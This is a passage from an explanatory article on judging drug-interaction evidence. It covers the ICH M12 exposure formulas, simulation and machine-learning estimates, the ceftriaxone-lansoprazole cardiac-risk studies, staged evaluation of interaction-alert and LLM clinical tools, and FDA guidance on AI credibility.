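The inhibitor divides clearance through the enzyme by 1 + I/Ki, so if I/Ki is 9, the enzyme works at a tenth of its normal rate. The other routes, which account for 1 − fm of normal clearance, are unaffected. Exposure is inversely proportional to clearance, so the exposure ratio is 1 divided by the fraction of clearance that remains.

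| fm | Clearance remaining | Exposure ratio | Ratio if the enzyme stopped completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 28% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 19% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 14.5% | 6.9 | 20 |

With the same blocking drug, raising fm from 0.80 to 0.95 nearly doubles the predicted ratio and moves the result from moderate to strong, across M12's threshold of 5.

The last column is 1 / (1 − fm), which also helps explain one of M12's thresholds. Companies generally need to run a clinical study on any enzyme that handles at least 25% of a drug's elimination. Completely blocking an enzyme that handles 25% would raise exposure about 1.33-fold, just above the 1.25-fold increase at which an interaction starts to count as weak.

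The concentration I is also uncertain. A swallowed drug passes through the liver before it reaches the rest of the body, so the liver is exposed to a higher concentration than a blood sample suggests. With M12's default values, a 500 mg tablet adds about 31 mg per litre to the blood entering the liver. If the peak in the general circulation is 3 mg per litre, the concentration entering the liver is 34 mg per litre, about eleven times as high. The defaults assume that the body absorbs the whole dose quickly, so they can produce false alarms, as the guideline acknowledges.

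M12's first screen, K > 50 × C, allows for this difference. When K equals 50 × C, the concentration in the general circulation would raise exposure by at most 2%, and eleven times that concentration would raise it by at most about 23%, still below a 1.25-fold increase.

The full M12 formula also covers enzymes in the gut wall, blockers that permanently disable an enzyme, and drugs that make the body produce more enzyme. If half of each dose normally survives the gut wall and a blocker stops all breakdown there, exposure doubles, so a ratio of 5.3 from the liver alone would become 10.5.

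Some drugs both block an enzyme and increase its production, and companies must calculate the two effects separately as well as together. Suppose a company predicts that a drug cuts the enzyme's activity to a quarter but makes the body produce four times as much of it. The effects cancel, and the predicted exposure ratio is 1. If the drug actually cuts activity only to a half, the enzyme works twice as fast as normal. A medicine cleared entirely by that enzyme would lose half its exposure and might stop working.

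If the calculated ratio stays between 0.80 and 1.25, the company can normally stop investigating the interaction. Otherwise it needs a more detailed simulation or a study in people.

### Simulating the body

A physiologically based pharmacokinetic (PBPK) model represents the body as a set of organs connected by blood flow, each with its own volume and amount of enzyme. It calculates the concentrations of both drugs over time, whereas the formula above uses a single value for I. A company can therefore simulate a different dose, a gap of several hours between the drugs, or a patient with little of the enzyme.

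Under M12, a simulation can replace a clinical study mainly when it extends one the company has already run. Once a study with a strong inhibitor has confirmed the model, the company can simulate weaker inhibitors. It can also simulate repeated doses after testing a single dose, or other doses of an inhibitor after confirming its effect on a sensitive test drug. Simulations can also support a conclusion that a drug does not inhibit an enzyme in patients. Models for transport proteins are much harder to confirm, so companies use them mostly to design studies.

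The formula shows why predicting from an existing study is safer than predicting without one. Before any study, an fm between 0.80 and 0.95 gives a ratio from 3.6 to 6.9 for the strong inhibitor. If the ratio measured in volunteers is then 5.3 and I/Ki is 9, fm must be 0.9, so a weaker inhibitor with I/Ki of 2 should give a ratio of 2.5. The study has determined fm, and the new prediction is smaller than an effect the company has already measured.

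Companies must also justify the model's inputs, state what question they are using it to answer and what role the answer will play, and rerun it with different values for the uncertain inputs. A regulator can then see whether a plausible error in fm, the fraction of the drug cleared by a given enzyme, would change the advice on the label.

### Simulations and learned estimates

M12 requires a model to be fit for its purpose but sets no numerical accuracy that its simulations must reach. Pharmacologists often count a predicted exposure ratio as successful if it is within a factor of two of the measured one. That is a loose standard for a prescriber. Clarithromycin raised simvastatin exposure tenfold in volunteers, so a predicted fivefold increase would count as successful. A doctor who relied on that prediction and cut the dose to a fifth would still give the patient twice the intended exposure.

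Machine-learning models can estimate the exposure ratio directly from the results of past clinical studies. Russell cites a review which found that models trained on enzyme activity and fm were reasonably accurate overall but tended to underestimate the strongest inhibition. The review attributes this to the models having no information on transport proteins. Another likely cause is that tenfold interactions are rare, so a model trained to minimise its average error will tend towards the smaller ratios that make up most of its data. Russell gives no error figures, so the article cannot show whether learned estimates are more or less accurate than simulations.

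Simulations are easier to correct than learned estimates. If a simulated ratio disagrees with a clinical study, the company can look for the wrong input, fix it and test the model against a second study. When a learned estimate is wrong, it is much harder to find out why. Learned estimates are therefore better suited to choosing which compounds to test than to setting a dose on a label, especially because models tend to do worse on new drugs.

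### Studies in people

For a clinical interaction study, researchers usually choose a partner drug whose effect on the enzyme is well established, and they report the average exposure ratio. M12 grades inducers, which lower exposure, as well as inhibitors. A strong inducer cuts exposure to a sensitive test drug by at least 80%, a moderate one by 50% up to 80%, and a weak one by 20% up to 50%.

These grades describe the effect on a drug that depends heavily on the enzyme. If the body clears only half of a drug's dose through that enzyme, a strong inhibitor can at most double exposure to the drug.

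The average can also hide large differences between people. Spanakis, De Pauw and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the loop* that the same predicted interaction may be irrelevant to one patient and serious for another, for instance because of their genes. Suppose two enzymes each clear half of a drug, and a second drug cuts one of them to a tenth of its normal activity. Most people's exposure to the first drug rises 1.8-fold. Someone born without the other enzyme can clear the first drug only through the weakened one, so their exposure starts at double the usual level and rises tenfold, to 20 times that of most people taking the first drug alone.

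M12 recommends recording which gene variants volunteers carry when those variants affect the enzyme. For some enzymes, a company can compare people with and without a working version of the enzyme instead of giving anyone a strong inhibitor.

These studies measure blood levels, usually in too few people to reveal a rare injury. M12 also leaves out most changes in absorption, such as those that acid-suppressing medicines cause. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH M12 on drug interaction studies* notes that M12 covers the gut less fully than the agency's earlier guideline, and that a concept paper proposes separate guidance.

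### Ceftriaxone with lansoprazole

A computer search of adverse-event reports suggested that ceftriaxone and lansoprazole together might lengthen the QT interval on an electrocardiogram (ECG). Ceftriaxone is an injected antibiotic that hospitals often use for pneumonia, and lansoprazole reduces stomach acid, so many older patients receive both. Heart muscle cells recover after each beat by releasing potassium through a channel called hERG. Blocking this channel delays recovery, which lengthens the QT interval. An interval above 500 milliseconds is a recognised danger sign for the fatal rhythm mentioned earlier.

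According to NEJM Journal Watch, nobody routinely tests combinations of drugs that have no known QT risk individually. Tal Lorberbaum of Columbia University, Nicholas Tatonetti of the TWOSIDES dataset and colleagues searched 1.8 million reports for such combinations in *Coupling Data Mining and Laboratory Experiments to Discover Drug Interactions* (2016).

*Common pair of drugs linked to increased risk* (Medical Xpress, 2016) describes how the team narrowed its list of drug pairs. Hundreds of pairs looked suspicious in the reports, and several dozen of those also showed a signal in patients' ECGs. The team then tested one of the four pairs with the largest effects. If 300 pairs had entered the ECG check and none really interacted, about 15 would still have passed at the usual 5% threshold. Picking the largest effects also favours pairs whose results were exaggerated by chance.

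The ECG check used 1.6 million recordings made between 1996 and 2014 from about 380,000 patients, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Big Data Analysis is "Next Frontier" in Identifying Harmful Drug Interactions* (2016). Patients on both drugs were 1.4 times as likely as those on only one to have a QT interval above 500 milliseconds. In white men the interval was up to 12 milliseconds longer. The Pharmaceutical Journal reports that 19.3% of men on both drugs had an interval above 500 milliseconds, compared with 14.2% and 12.8% of men on only one or the other.

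Reporting habits or publicity could not lengthen an interval on an ECG, so this step ruled them out as the whole explanation. But patients who received both drugs may have been sicker. To remove that possibility, the team measured potassium flow through hERG channels in cells. The two drugs together blocked the channel at concentrations that patients reach. The team also tested lansoprazole with cefuroxime, a related antibiotic with no signal in the reports, and found no significant effect in the ECGs or the cells. Without that comparison, the method might have shown an effect for any pair of drugs.

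The cell experiment shows that the effect is possible, but not that it harms anyone. Columbia announced the work under the title *Dangerous Drug Interactions Uncovered with Data Science*. But in an editorial in the same journal issue, Dan Roden of Vanderbilt University judged the findings too inconclusive to justify advising even patients at risk of a long QT interval against taking the two drugs together. He suggested a small clinical trial.

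### From ECGs to cardiac arrests

Seven years later, *Ceftriaxone and the Risk of Ventricular Arrhythmia, Cardiac Arrest, and Death* (Bai, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2023) became the first large study of harm to patients. It used records from 13 Ontario hospitals for 2015 to 2021. All 31,152 patients took ceftriaxone with a proton pump inhibitor, a type of acid reducer, and 3,747 of them took lansoprazole. Comparing the lansoprazole patients with people on similar medicines, rather than people who took none, made the groups more alike.

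| Outcome in hospital | Lansoprazole | Other acid reducers | Extra risk after adjustment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous heart rhythm or cardiac arrest | 3.4% | 1.2% | 1.7 points (1.1 to 2.3) |
| Death from any cause | 19.9% | 10.1% | 7.4 points (6.1 to 8.8) |

The first row implies one extra event for every 59 patients, a large risk for such a common combination. But the second row is hard to explain by heart rhythm alone, because even if every extra event in the first row had been fatal, that would account for less than a quarter of the extra deaths. Most of the remaining gap is probably because patients in the lansoprazole group were sicker, which would also have led to more cardiac arrests. Bai and colleagues accept that unmeasured differences may explain part of the gap in deaths.

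The researchers calculated that an unmeasured factor could fully explain the extra arrests only if it raised the risk of arrest 3.7-fold and was 3.7 times as common among lansoprazole patients, which they thought unlikely. But before adjustment, lansoprazole patients were about five times as likely to have been in intensive care before treatment and four times as likely to have been admitted after inhaling food or fluid. The adjustment balanced those two factors, but hospital codes may not capture how frail patients were or how much trouble they had swallowing.

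Another problem is that lansoprazole patients stayed in hospital for a median of 12.6 days, compared with 7.0 for the others, so they had longer to suffer an arrest that the study would count. The records did not give the dates of arrests, so the team could not compare risks per day. Dividing the unadjusted risks by the median stays reduces the ratio from 2.9 to about 1.6. This rough check suggests that the study may overstate the effect.

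The study also had no ECGs, and only 8 of the 126 events in the lansoprazole group were recorded as dangerous heart rhythms. The other 118 were cardiac arrests, which have many causes. The results still held when the team excluded patients already in intensive care and when they compared lansoprazole with pantoprazole alone.

### Conflicting evidence

*Unexpected Sudden Deaths Following the Co-administration of Ceftriaxone and Lansoprazole* (Harada, Nakanishi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 146 sudden deaths over ten years at a Tokyo hospital. Three patients had received both drugs in the previous 24 hours. All three were on dialysis, and one also took an antidepressant that lengthens the QT interval. None of the first recordings after collapse showed the rhythm that QT lengthening would cause, although that rhythm could have ended before staff connected a monitor.

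The report doesn't give the number of patients who took both drugs without dying. If 2% of the hospital's patients were on both on a given day, about three of the 146 would be expected to be on both by chance alone. Harada and colleagues cite a Japanese database study by Mitsuboshi and colleagues that found more dangerous heart rhythms and cardiac arrests in patients taking both drugs. But lansoprazole is the only drug of its class sold in Japan as a tablet that dissolves in the mouth, which makes it popular for older patients. The Japanese result could therefore share the Ontario study's bias towards frail people.

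Other evidence casts doubt on whether the risk is specific to lansoprazole. *A Cautionary Tale of Combination Ceftriaxone and Lansoprazole* (2025), a commentary on the risk to children, cites a study of nearly 25,000 adults in intensive care in which acid reducers of this class were associated with longer QT intervals. The risk was greatest for lansoprazole and pantoprazole. Pantoprazole is the obvious replacement for lansoprazole, so switching might reduce the risk less than the Ontario figures suggest.

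*Real-world evaluation of ceftriaxone-related safety events* found similarly low rates of cardiac arrest and emergency calls with ceftriaxone and related antibiotics. The patients took pantoprazole, so the study did not test the suspected pair. The three cardiac events attributed to ceftriaxone happened within 15 minutes of a dose, so the researchers suggested an allergic reaction as the cause.

Roden's proposed trial would settle the first question. If the difference between a volunteer's two ECG readings has a standard deviation of 15 milliseconds, about 20 volunteers would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-millisecond effect. Confirming the harm would take many more people, because detecting a rise in cardiac arrests from 1.2% to 2.9% would require about 1,100 patients in each group, randomly assigned to lansoprazole or another acid reducer.

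### When to study and when to warn

In 2016 the reports alone justified more research but not a warning. Hundreds of drug pairs looked suspicious and only several dozen passed the ECG check, so most warnings would have been about pairs that failed it. The reports also did not include a rate of harm, so a prescriber could not have weighed the risk against the benefit of either drug.

By 2023 a doctor had better reasons to switch acid reducers, even without proof. If there were only a 10% chance that the drugs cause the extra arrests in the Ontario study, switching would still prevent an average of one arrest per 590 patients, and it would have little downside if another acid reducer works as well. A hospital could make the switch without adding an alert by changing its default acid reducer.

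The grades below reflect which mistakes each kind of evidence leaves possible.

| Evidence | What could still be wrong | Example | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's score or an excess of reports | Chance, wrong labels or reporting habits | Aspirin with bortezomib | Study the pair |
| A laboratory test or cell experiment | Too little drug may reach the target in patients | A compound that fails M12's first screen | Calculate the effect, then test in people if necessary |
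| Patient records that fit a known mechanism | Patients taking both drugs may be sicker | Ceftriaxone with lansoprazole | Switch if an alternative is easy, and run a trial |
| A clinical study that measured the effect | The effect may cause little harm | Simvastatin with verapamil | Put dosing advice on the label |
| A well-understood effect and harm in large patient studies | The risk for a particular patient | An anticoagulant with an NSAID | Warn the prescriber |

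Database editors should lower an interaction's grade when better evidence contradicts it. For example, if a clinical study finds that a strong CYP3A inhibitor has no effect on a drug, they can generally remove warnings based on predicted interactions between that drug and weaker CYP3A inhibitors, even if a model still gives those pairs high scores.

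## Testing the tool before it guides care

Even when evidence shows that a drug interaction is real, software that warns about it may not help patients. The software may not find the second medicine in the patient's record, or the warning may appear after the first dose. A doctor may respond to a correct warning by withholding a drug the patient urgently needs. Developers and hospitals look for these problems by testing a tool in stages, each closer to ordinary care than the last.

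*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* sets out six stages for tools that help choose heart-rhythm drugs. Malone (2023) describes a shorter plan for interaction alerts that take account of the individual patient, in which researchers build the alerts from evidence, check them on health records and then evaluate them in real time. For a tool that checks interactions, the stages could look like this:

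| Stage | Question | Result that should stop the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Later data and other hospitals | Does it work on prescriptions from another time and place? | It misses more dangerous pairs, or gives more false warnings, than the hospital's limit |
| Silent trial | Does it work on live data? | Missing medicine lists, late answers or too many false warnings |
| Simulated use with planted errors | Do people catch the tool's mistakes? | At the tool's real error rate, people do worse with it than without it |
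| Small supervised introduction | Can staff use it safely with real patients? | Delayed treatment or harm that reviewers trace to the tool |
| Controlled trial | Are patients better off? | More harm, or too little benefit to justify the tool |
| Monitoring after launch | Does it still work? | A fall in accuracy, or an update that nobody tested |

Before each test, a hospital should write down which results it would accept, because people who have already paid for a tool can justify almost any result.

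### Later data and other hospitals

If a developer splits prescriptions at random, the same doctors, prescribing habits and often patients appear in both the training and test data. A test on later prescriptions is harder because it includes newly approved medicines. A test at another hospital is harder still because the patients, drug list and abbreviations differ.

The same product can also perform differently from one hospital to the next. *How safe are electronic prescribing systems?* (Heed, 2025), a doctoral thesis, reports results from 45 UK hospitals that used a test called ePRaSE. Hospital staff create fictional patients in their own prescribing system, enter risky prescriptions and record how the system responds. Scores varied regardless of which company had supplied the software, and many hospitals could improve its settings. A good result at one hospital is therefore weak evidence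 that the same product will perform well at another.

A tool that passes a test on stored records can still fail in live use. Suppose a doctor prescribes ibuprofen at 9 a.m. and a nurse adds the patient's rivaroxaban to the record at noon. The stored record contains both drugs, so the tool finds the interaction in a retrospective test, but at 9 a.m. the tool would have missed it.

### Silent trials

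In a silent trial, the tool runs on live cases while its output stays hidden from the clinicians giving care. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes one at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, for a model that predicts how long children with heart conditions will stay. Over six months, the software stored a prediction for each of 1,052 admissions, and the researchers compared the predictions with the actual lengths of stay.

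For a drug tool, the review of heart-rhythm tools recommends recording missing data, response times, calibration, accuracy in different patient groups, and how often patients fall outside the group the tool was built for. The developers should lock the model before the trial so that it doesn't change partway through.

Scoring a silent trial is harder for drug interactions than for hospital stays. If a pharmacist notices ibuprofen with rivaroxaban and stops the ibuprofen, the patient may never bleed, and a researcher who counts bleeds would score the tool's correct warning as false. Reviewers should judge the prescription as the doctor first wrote it. Another option, suggested in *AI as an intervention*, is to measure something closely linked to the harm, such as an abnormal blood test instead of a bleed.

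Missed interactions are harder to count than correct warnings. The tool in the earlier example flags 585 of 10,000 pairs, and pharmacists can review them all. The ten dangerous pairs it misses are among the other 9,415. A random sample of 940 of those would contain one miss on average, so a silent trial can accurately measure the share of warnings that are correct, but gives a poor estimate of the share of dangerous pairs missed. Reviewing only unflagged patients on high-risk medicines, such as anticoagulants, would find more misses for the same effort.

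Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports on a review that found researchers run silent trials in widely different ways, with no formal guidelines. Some trials used measures with no clinical value, and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. The university's researchers lead CANAIRI, a project that is writing guidance, and they want silent trials to become mandatory.

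### Planted errors

A silent trial also can't show how people will react to the tool, because nobody sees its output. Researchers can test this in simulated use, where pharmacists or doctors review fictional or past prescriptions with the tool. The researchers know the right answer for each prescription and make some of the tool's answers wrong on purpose. The experiment by Lyell and colleagues described earlier is a good model. A hospital can repeat the break-even calculation for that experiment, using the error rate from its silent trial, to see whether its own tool would do more good than harm.

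The planted errors should include dangerous drug pairs that the tool fails to flag, and these should resemble its real misses, such as interactions with new drugs.

Good results in a simulation may not be repeated on a busy ward. Because its patients are fictional, a simulation also can't measure the harm caused by waiting for a medicine, so testing the warfarin warning described below this way might have made it look like a complete success.

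### A small supervised introduction

The tool then goes to one ward or pharmacy, where a pharmacist still checks every prescription independently and staff can switch the tool off. The hospital records overrides, review times and delayed doses, and someone reads the notes of every patient whose treatment changed because of a warning.

Introducing the tool to a small number of patients can reveal common problems but not rare ones. If none of n patients is harmed, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of harm is about 3/n, or 1% for 300 patients. If serious bleeds happen to 0.5% of patients on a risky drug combination, there is a 22% chance that 300 such patients would have none even if the tool did nothing to protect them.

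### The warfarin warning trial

A trial of a simple rule that used no AI shows why hospitals need controlled trials. The antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole makes bleeding much more likely in patients taking warfarin. At the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, pharmacists already phoned clinicians who prescribed the two together, but some went on prescribing them. Brian Strom and colleagues tested whether a warning that blocked the order would work better. They published the results in 2010, and Strom and Schinnar (2011) give a detailed account in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*.

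The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians at two hospitals, nearly all of them junior doctors, to the new warning or to the usual phone call. The warning stated that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. Clinicians could get past it by calling the pharmacy or entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection. They gave that reason for only seven alerts.

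The team counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. For the control group, they used the moments when the warning would have appeared.

| | Blocking warning | Phone call |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts, shown or hidden | 194 | 148 |
| Clinicians who triggered them | 55 | 45 |
| Patients | 52 | 44 |
| No reorder within ten minutes | 57% | 13.5% |

The warning cut the odds of reordering the drug by 88%, which Strom and Schinnar describe as clinicians being 88% less likely to reorder it. The share of alerts followed by a reorder fell by about half, from 86.5% to 43%. The ten-minute limit may also make the warning look more effective than it was, because a pharmacist's call that changed the prescription an hour later would not count. The warning worked best in the first three months, and its effect then declined steadily, although the two groups still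 differed at the end.

Each month the researchers looked for patients whose treatment the warning had disrupted, and found four. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get the preventive antibiotic treatment they needed. The other two went without warfarin, one for one day and the other for three days. The team found no infection or clot in the patients' records that the delays could have caused.

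The university's ethics board nevertheless stopped the trial after six of its planned seven months. At the start, the board had been so sure the warning would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical.

The researchers did not measure bleeding, so they could not tell whether the warning did more good than harm. *Warfarin Interactions With Antibiotics in the Ambulatory Care Setting*, a study of outpatients, provides figures for a rough estimate. It used the INR, a blood test of how slowly blood clots, which doctors usually try to keep between 2 and 3 in patients on warfarin. The INR reached 5 or more in 8.6% of patients who took an antibiotic that slows the breakdown of warfarin, compared with 2.6% of a control group who were also ill. If the warning kept 44% of its 52 patients from taking the combination, that is about 23 people, one or two of whom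 avoided an INR that high. However, four patients had their treatment disrupted. The estimate is crude, since a high INR does not always lead to bleeding and a delay does not always cause injury, but it does not suggest a clear benefit.

Disruption affected one in 13 patients whose clinicians saw the warning. A supervised introduction with only 30 such patients would have had about a 90% chance of revealing at least one case.

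Another alert also backfired. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing. In one study, however, surgical infections rose after an alert prompted doctors to shorten preventive antibiotic courses for heart surgery patients.

### How many patients a trial needs

A trial needs enough patients to separate a real effect from chance. For a trial with two equal groups, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and the usual 5% threshold, the number in each group is

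n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of patients harmed without the tool and p₂ the share harmed with it. Suppose a tool targets warfarin with interacting antibiotics and halves the harm. The 8.6% comes from the outpatient study, and the 0.5% is invented.

| Outcome | Without the tool | With the tool | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| INR of 5 or more | 8.6% | 4.3% | 510 |
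| Serious bleed | 0.5% | 0.25% | 9,400 |
| Serious bleed, if prescribers ignore half the warnings | 0.5% | 0.375% | 44,000 |

At the two Pennsylvania hospitals, 96 patients qualified for the warning in six months, including the control group. At that rate, the bleeding trial in the second row would take nearly a century, and the INR trial about five years. Researchers can shorten the trials by recruiting many hospitals or testing warnings about many interactions at once.

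The real number would be higher, because researchers usually randomise clinicians instead of patients. A doctor who learns from a warning on Monday will remember it on Tuesday, so the same doctor can't serve in both groups. But patients of one doctor tend to have similar results, and each one therefore adds less information. The required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of patients per doctor and r measures their similarity, from 0 to 1. With 50 patients per doctor and r = 0.01, the factor is 1.49, and 9,400 patients per group become 14,000.

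### AI tools in live care

AI Consult, which Penda Health uses in its primary care clinics in Kenya, has come further through these stages than any other AI tool. It covers whole consultations, including diagnosis and treatment, not only medicines. A language model reads the clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, where red means the clinician should review the advice.

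Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 records from 2024. The tool's advice followed local guidelines in 99% of cases but included a harmful recommendation in 7.8%. Of those 115 recommendations, 67 ended up in the final notes. In 118 other cases, the clinician's first notes contained a risk that was fully resolved by the final version. By that count the tool helped more often than it hurt, but the count doesn't reflect how serious each case was.

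*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool, and clinicians who had it made fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured what happened to patients. In the trial, 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, saw 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

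Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. It failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, and the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the 16 clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the tool group and 401 in the other. The result is compatible with a modest benefit or none.

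Officers with the tool wrote better treatment plans, and independent reviewers attributed no serious harm to it. The trial could not settle whether the tool causes rare harms, since the researchers cite an estimate that this would take more than 100,000 patients. The small effect may be partly due to how officers responded to the tool's advice. Of 1,000 pieces of advice that came with a red alert, a panel rated 92% safe and appropriate, but officers followed only 20% in full and ignored 23%. The panel considered most of the officers' decisions unjustified.

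The table sets the Kenyan evaluations beside the Shanghai study of pharmacists described earlier.

| Evaluation | Stage reached | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Shanghai | Past prescriptions, reviewed under study conditions | Pharmacists' accuracy and speed |
| Agweyu and colleagues, record review | Live use, checked afterwards | Harmful advice and its uptake |
| *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* | Live comparison of clinicians | Clinicians' errors |
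| Agweyu and colleagues, randomised trial | Controlled trial | Treatment failure within 14 days |

None of these four evaluations measured bleeding or any other injury from drug interactions. Language models that detect harm from cancer immunotherapy are at an earlier stage of testing. Zitu, Owen and colleagues (2025) reviewed these models in *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events* and knew of none that had been tested in a prospective trial.

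Older kinds of software also tend to improve prescribing more than they improve health. ReachMD summarises a 2026 analysis of 74 randomised trials of digital tools for medication safety. The tools raised the odds of better prescribing and monitoring by 46%, but raised the odds of avoiding harm by only 17%, a figure based on just 12 trials. In a trial of MedSafer, software that suggests which medicines older patients could stop, doctors prescribed fewer inappropriate medicines, but Hospital Healthcare Europe reports no change in harm from drugs. An improvement in prescribing is a reason to run the larger trial, which is still needed to find out whether the tool reduces harm.

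According to HealthDay (2026), University of Toronto researchers found that only three of 1,357 AI medical devices authorised by the FDA had undergone an evaluation of clinical effectiveness.

### What the reporting standards require

Four standards cover different parts of this path:

- TRIPOD+AI is a checklist for papers that develop or test a prediction model. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, published it, and its 27 main items run from the title to the discussion, including data sharing and the involvement of patients.
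- PROBAST+AI helps readers judge whether a prediction study is biased. *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, one of the first reviews to use it, lists 16 questions on how researchers developed the model and 18 on how they evaluated it. They cover the participants and data, the inputs, the outcome and the analysis.
- DECIDE-AI applies to early use with real clinicians and, as *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* describes it, covers safety and human factors.
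- CONSORT-AI applies to randomised trials. Researchers must state which version of the AI they used, how they handled poor input data, how people worked with the output and what errors occurred.

Published trials of generative AI often leave out details about the tool and its errors. In *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026) checked 74 reports of trials in medicine against the CONSORT-AI checklist. Only 23% fully reported the AI version, 36.5% fully reported an analysis of errors, and none fully reported how the researchers handled poor input data. The checklist also omits the model's instructions and settings, which can change a chatbot's answers.

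The paper on the Kenyan trial gives more detail than most, including the model's settings. But it names a May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and enrolment began in April, so the first patients may have had advice from a different release.

Most published interaction tools would not meet these standards, partly because the standards concern predictions about patients, while most interaction models predict facts about drug pairs. A benchmark paper, for example, has no participants or clinical setting to report. But other requirements do apply, and many interaction studies miss them. The ClinicalKey AI study described earlier did not report which version of the tool it tested. Models that treat unstudied pairs as safe would do badly on PROBAST+AI's questions about the outcome, because the researchers never established whether half of the drug pairs in their test data interact. *Navigating the Pharma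 4.0 revolution*, which applied the older version of PROBAST to AI papers on drug development, rated most of them at high risk of bias and judged them better suited to generating hypotheses than to clinical use.

### Monitoring after launch

A successful trial covers one version of a tool, in certain hospitals, over a limited period. Afterwards, counting warnings can reveal a sudden fault. The tool in the earlier example gives about 585 warnings per 10,000 pairs, and if the pairs are independent, chance makes that number vary by about 24 either way (one standard deviation). A month with only 500 warnings from 10,000 pairs would be more than three standard deviations low. The cause might be a failed data feed or a changed cut-off, and the hospital should find out before prescribers assume that fewer warnings mean safer prescriptions.

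Accuracy can fall even when the count stays steady, so hospitals also need to audit unflagged prescriptions, as described earlier, and run similar checks on a sample of warnings. Zitu and colleagues recommend keeping a record of the model version, prompts, thresholds and every override. Without this record, nobody can tell which version gave a wrong answer.

Staff reports add cases that audits miss. ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Such reports can reveal a new kind of failure, but they don't include the number of times the tool worked. Spontaneous reports of drug reactions have the same weakness.

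Little is known about how well hospitals do any of this. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found many recommendations about ownership, feedback and retiring old models, but little direct evidence of what organisations do in practice.

### What to retest after a change

An update can improve a tool's average performance and still make it less safe for its users. Suppose the old version catches 90 of 100 dangerous drug pairs in a test and the new one catches 92. The new version might catch six pairs that the old one missed but no longer catch four that the old one did. Pharmacists who have learned to rely on the tool for those four pairs would lose the warning and would not be told. The developer should therefore run both versions on the same prescriptions and have a pharmacist examine every pair where the results differ.

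| Change | What could go wrong | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model, prompt or search source | The tool misses pairs it used to catch | Both versions on the same prescriptions, then a short silent trial |
| New medicines on the drug list | The model has no training data for them | Unseen-drug tests, and whether the tool abstains when it should |
| Edited database entries or a new cut-off | Too many warnings or too few | Last month's prescriptions, counting the warnings |
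| New patients, such as a kidney ward | Different doses, risks and share of dangerous pairs | A local silent trial, with calibration and positive predictive value |
| New wording or screen design | People respond differently | Simulated use with planted errors |

No hospital can repeat a trial of 19,000 patients for every release. These shorter tests are a reasonable substitute if a new version does at least as well on the same cases and keeps the same role. If it takes on a new role, such as blocking orders instead of displaying a notice, the old trial no longer applies. Pharmacists at the Pennsylvania hospitals were already warning about combining warfarin with the antibiotic, and the delays appeared when software began to block the order.

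Hospitals that use a commercial chatbot may not control when the model changes. They can ask the supplier to tell them in advance what will change and to keep the old version available until they finish their tests. If the supplier refuses, the hospital's test results may apply to a version it no longer has.

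## What regulators require, and whether a tool may decide alone

Hospitals and developers choose most of the tests described so far. Whether a regulator also asks for them depends on how the prediction is used. Drug regulators examine predictions that a company submits as evidence about a medicine, and device regulators examine some of the software that advises doctors. A laboratory that uses the same model to choose its next experiment may not need to satisfy either regulator.

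### The FDA's framework for AI evidence

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is a draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It does not ask whether a model is good in general. A company has to show that the output is credible for one context of use, meaning the specific question the model answers and the role its output plays in the decision. The draft has seven steps:

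1. Define the question.
2. Define the context of use, including any other evidence that will help answer the question.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the model's output is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this context of use.

Model risk combines model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is the weight of the model's output relative to the other evidence. Decision consequence is the severity and likelihood of the harm that a wrong decision could cause.

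FDA illustrates this with two invented cases. In one, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone decides which trial participants may go home after a dose instead of staying under observation for 24 hours. The model's influence and the consequence of an error are both high, so the risk is high. In the other, a model checks how full each vial of an injectable drug is. A wrong volume could lead to dosing errors, so the consequence is high, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch, so the model's influence is low and the overall risk is medium.

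The consequence depends on the decision, whatever model the company uses. If the model falls short at step 7, the company can therefore reduce the risk by adding other evidence, which lowers the model's influence. It can also test the model more rigorously, add safeguards, change the modelling approach, or give up that use of the model.

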